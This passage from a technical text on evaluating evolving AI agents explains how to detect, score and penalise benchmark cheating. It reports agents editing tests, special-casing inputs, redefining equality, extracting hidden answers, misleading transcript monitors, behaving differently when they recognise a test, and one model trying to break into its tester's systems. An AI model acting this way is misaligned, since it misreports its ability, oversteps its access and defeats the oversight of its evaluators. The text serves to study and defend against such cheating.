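The most thorough way to check the evolving tests would be to run every candidate on every possible test. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) uses a problem small enough to make this possible, and calculates the correlation between candidates' scores on the evolving tests and their scores on all tests. A correlation near 1 means that the evolving tests are a good guide to performance on all tests, while a fall towards 0 means that selection no longer favours the candidates that perform best overall.

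With larger problems, a developer can calculate the same correlation on a reference test. Suppose the developer runs 16 candidates on 50 tasks in each generation, so ten generations take 8,000 runs. Testing only the best candidate on 400 reference tasks every ten generations adds 400 runs, or 5%, and is enough to notice a cycle if the developer compares the result with earlier ones. Calculating the correlation requires testing all 16 candidates, which adds 6,400 runs, or 80%. The developer could avoid most of these extra runs by waiting to test all 16 until the evolving tests stop separating them.

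Checking an evaluator for drift takes few runs but a lot of human work. With 400 labelled examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a drop of 1 or 2 points could be chance. If experts need half an hour per paper, 400 labels take 200 hours. New kinds of work also require new labels.

The developer also must not use the reference test to select candidates. If the developer goes back to an earlier candidate whenever the reference score falls, the test gradually becomes less reliable, like any other hidden test used for selection. It will also eventually become too easy. The developer can then add harder tasks, but should keep some of the old ones for a while so that new scores can be compared with earlier ones.

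## Detecting cheats and deciding how to score them

Hidden, generated and evolving tests make many tricks useless, but some candidates will still cheat successfully. A developer has to check how the high scorers got their points, but every method of checking misses some cheats and flags some honest candidates. The developer also has to decide how to score runs with cheating, and that choice alone can change which candidate wins.

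### Comparing scores

The easiest check is to compare a candidate's visible score with its hidden score, as Zhao and colleagues do in SpecBench. A large gap may come from cheating, but it can also come from honest but flawed work or from luck. In the earlier example with 16 candidates and 100 tasks, luck alone would make an honest winner score about 8 points lower on the hidden test than on the visible one. The comparison also misses any trick that works equally well on both sets of tasks.

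Another check is to rerun the candidate in a clean environment, without the files, network access or permissions it could have exploited. Wahi did this with the agents that had copied cached answers. The drop in score shows how much a candidate depended on whatever the developer removed, which may include tools needed for honest work. A clean environment doesn't expose a trick built into the candidate. For example, a compiler containing a table of expected outputs would score just as well.

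### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

A developer can also include tasks that have no honest solution, so that a pass is evidence of cheating. Wahi's agents were exposed by a case that was faulty by accident, and Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them *canaries*. A perfect score triggers an audit before the loop accepts anything. If a candidate cheats on 30% of all tasks, including canaries, the chance of detecting it is 30% with one canary and 83% with five.

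*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds benchmarks from such tasks. It starts with SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and uses a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the written task. A *one-off* variant changes one expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. A *conflicting* variant keeps the original test and adds a second one that contradicts it. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong.

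Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench variants by running the changed tests on the program with and without the known correct repair. They discarded a variant if either version passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off variants and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, counted a test's calls to a function so that they could change the answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

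*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench variants on newer Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. All the cheats used special-casing, and no model passed a conflicting task. The study is small and has a single author. Its rates are not directly comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues because it used different instructions and a different harness.

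Small changes to the instructions had large effects in both studies:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
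| Notice that an AI will review the session | One-off LiveCodeBench | Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Instruction not to special-case tests | One-off LiveCodeBench | Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A developer should therefore treat a cheating rate as a property of the model, the instructions and the test together. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety.

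Impossible tasks measure what a candidate does when honest work can't succeed, which may differ from what it does on ordinary tasks. They also need a secure environment. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes what happened when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

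### Reading the record

Most agents leave a transcript of their commands, edits and messages, which a person, a language model or a set of fixed rules can search for cheating. Testers can measure how much such a search misses by using impossible tasks, where any run that passes must have cheated.

Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the tasks involve many files. In one case they missed, the agent had written code that contradicted its task, and the monitor accepted the agent's justification that this was for "backward compatibility".

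In Ghosh's study, a language model caught all 55 cheats in the main data, while fixed rules caught 27. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. The language model may have done so well because the cheats were plain special cases in short programs. In three runs, Sonnet changed a failing test, ran it and then restored it, which was visible in the record of the run but not in the final code.

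Longer tasks are harder to judge. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs without looking up the source code. When the agents had internet access, a majority of nine language-model judges found cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, but the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks. If "disagreed" means any split vote, the majority verdict could still be reliable. Nine independent judges who are each right 95% of the time would be unanimous on only 63% of tasks, yet their majority would almost never be wrong. Real judges often make the same mistakes, though, so the majority can still be wrong, and Yang and colleagues decided to block internet access instead of relying on the judges.

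Searching for fixed patterns can also flag honest work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) searched the records of eight models for signs of cheating, such as inspecting a system's build configuration. All eight inspected it on one task, but that task was to repair a build failure, which is a good reason to inspect the configuration.

Asking the candidate whether it cheated is easy but unreliable. In Ghosh's study, the models admitted all 55 cheats when asked for a final report, although Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 without being asked. But on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, every model tested attempted to cheat in some runs, and the models did not consistently admit it when asked. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either. AISI also uses a language model to monitor for cheating, but it treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound and reviews transcripts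 by hand before publishing capability results.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when cheats are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates cheat, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 2.5% of honest candidates, about the rate in Ghosh's study. It would flag about 250 honest candidates along with the 10 cheats. The developer can avoid this by auditing the winners first. In the earlier example with the 5-point trick, about nine of the ten top scorers cheated, so almost every alarm among them would be correct.

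### Three scoring rules

Suppose that a candidate solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. The developer can score it in three ways:

| Cheating counts as | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| No result (discard the run) | 50 / 70 | 71% |
| Success | 80 / 100 | 80% |

A rival that solves 60 tasks honestly and never cheats scores 60% under all three rules. It wins only if cheating counts as failure.

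The candidate's real ability could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how many of the 30 tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheats as failures assumes that it could have solved none of them, which is unfair if it cheated on tasks it could have done. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible variants of easy tasks than on those of hard ones.

Counting cheats as successes selects for earning points by any means. Discarding them gives an accurate score only if the candidate would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. If it cheats mainly on tasks it would have failed, discarding the cheats removes those failures from its score. A candidate that solves 20 easy tasks and openly cheats on the other 80 would score 100%. Discarding cheats therefore selects for cheating on hard tasks, even when the developer catches every case. Counting cheats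 as failures selects for honest success and for cheating that the developer fails to detect.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of rule made a large difference when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate in June 2026. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

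| Cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first figure placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last placed it far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheats left no data for several long tasks, so there was little evidence of where Sol's success rate falls below 50%. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

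The problem continued after Sol. That November, METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that such capabilities were getting harder to measure.

The rule for scoring cheats hardly matters when there are few of them. Anthropic (2026) published a score of 53.1% for Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, then improved its cheating detection, found three more cheats and corrected the score to 53.0%.

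### Re-testing on a repaired task

A developer can replace these assumptions with a measurement by repairing the 30 tasks and running the candidate on them again. If it solves 12 of them honestly, its score is 62%, higher than the rival's 60%.

Re-testing only the candidate that cheated can be unfair to its rival. Some candidates cheat only after an honest attempt fails, so a re-test gives them a second honest attempt. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, a second attempt raises the chance of solving the task to 64%. The developer can avoid this by running all the candidates on the repaired tasks and using only the new results.

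If the fault was in the grader, the developer may not need new runs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a grader that failed whenever an agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also changed. Two models lost credit for 44 runs this way, and the repaired grader restored it without any change to the agents' code. But a repaired test can be too easy. The best system failed only 4 of the 642 tasks in the new version, which could no longer separate the top four systems.

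### How penalties select for hidden cheating

Penalties change which kinds of cheating survive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates cheat. An audit catches 90 of them, and the developer removes those. The other 10 use a trick the audit can't detect, and they are selected as parents because they score highly. If each has ten offspring that inherit the trick, the next generation contains 100 hidden cheats. Suppose new edits add 20 more cheats, 18 detectable and 2 hidden.

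| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats the audit catches | 90 | 18 |
| Cheats the audit misses | 10 | 102 |
| Share caught | 90% | 15% |

The developer sees the number of detected cheats fall by 80%, although the total has risen from 100 to 120.

This happens because the offspring inherit whatever made the cheating hard to detect. If the 10 had escaped by luck, the audit would catch about 90% of their offspring too, or 108 of the 120 cheats. A second audit that works differently is therefore more useful than repeating the first, because it may catch cheating that the first always misses.

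Training models under monitoring can create similar pressure. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that models may learn to evade the monitors because this is the most efficient way to earn their reward. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR warned that if future models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection.

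### Penalise, disqualify or repair?

If cheating only counts as failure, a candidate loses nothing by cheating on a task that it would have failed anyway. The developer can change this by subtracting points. Let *d* be the chance of detection and *p* the penalty, measured in solved tasks. Cheating on a hopeless task then loses points on average if

*p > (1 − d) / d*

If the audit has a 90% chance of detecting a cheat, a penalty of 0.11 tasks is enough. If the chance is 42%, the lowest rate among Zhong and colleagues' monitors, the penalty has to exceed 1.4 tasks. No penalty works against a trick the audit never detects.

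*Disqualifying a lineage* means removing a candidate and all its descendants. This makes sense if the trick is in the harness code, because the descendants inherit it. The developer can then restart from the last ancestor without the trick, but loses any useful changes made since. Disqualification makes less sense if the cheating comes from a frozen model that every lineage shares. False alarms also do much more damage. If each run without cheating has an independent 2.5% chance of being flagged, a candidate that never cheats has a 92% chance of at least one flag in 100 tasks. A developer should therefore confirm the trick before discarding a lineage, for example by removing the suspicious code and repeating the test.

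Repairing the test stops all candidates from exploiting the fault, including those the audit missed. This is usually the best response, but it can make honest work harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read but not edit the tests restored their honest performance, though they could still special-case them. Repairs also fix only known faults, and BenchJack often found new ones in repaired benchmarks. Penalties are still useful for cheating that the developer can detect but not yet prevent.

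### Candidates that recognise a test

A candidate can also distort a ranking without exploiting any fault, by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Some models can recognise tests. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a benchmark, identified it as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. The Decoder reports a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 at telling tests of agents from real use. METR also saw Sol reason about its test environment.

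Suppose that three candidates recognise 40% of the test tasks. R holds back on those tasks, S works the same way everywhere, and T takes extra care when it recognises a test:

| Candidate | Success on recognised tasks | Success on other tasks and in real use | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 30% | 70% | 54% |
| S | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| T | 75% | 55% | 63% |

The test ranks them T, S, R, the reverse of their order in real use. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't help, because the candidates would recognise those just as often.

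A loop that keeps high scorers tends to eliminate candidates like R and favour candidates like T. Holding back becomes more common only if a low score brings an advantage. Ofria's digital organisms came to hold back because the test removed any mutant that replicated too fast. A developer who rejects candidates for being too good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, would create the same pressure.

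Audits for cheating can also favour candidates that recognise them. A candidate that cheats on ordinary tasks but leaves canaries alone will pass the audit and keep its inflated score. Ghosh tested for similar behaviour by falsely telling Sonnet that one of its tools was unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and did not use that tool for any of the cheats. Four cases are too few to rule out such behaviour, and Ghosh could not see the model's reasoning.

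A developer can detect the problem by comparing results on obvious tests with results on tasks that look like real work, such as copies of past jobs. With 400 tasks of each kind and success rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The comparison can therefore expose R and T, whose results differ by 40 and 20 points, but a difference of 5 points could be chance. The two sets must also be equally difficult, which the developer can check with a system too simple to recognise a test.
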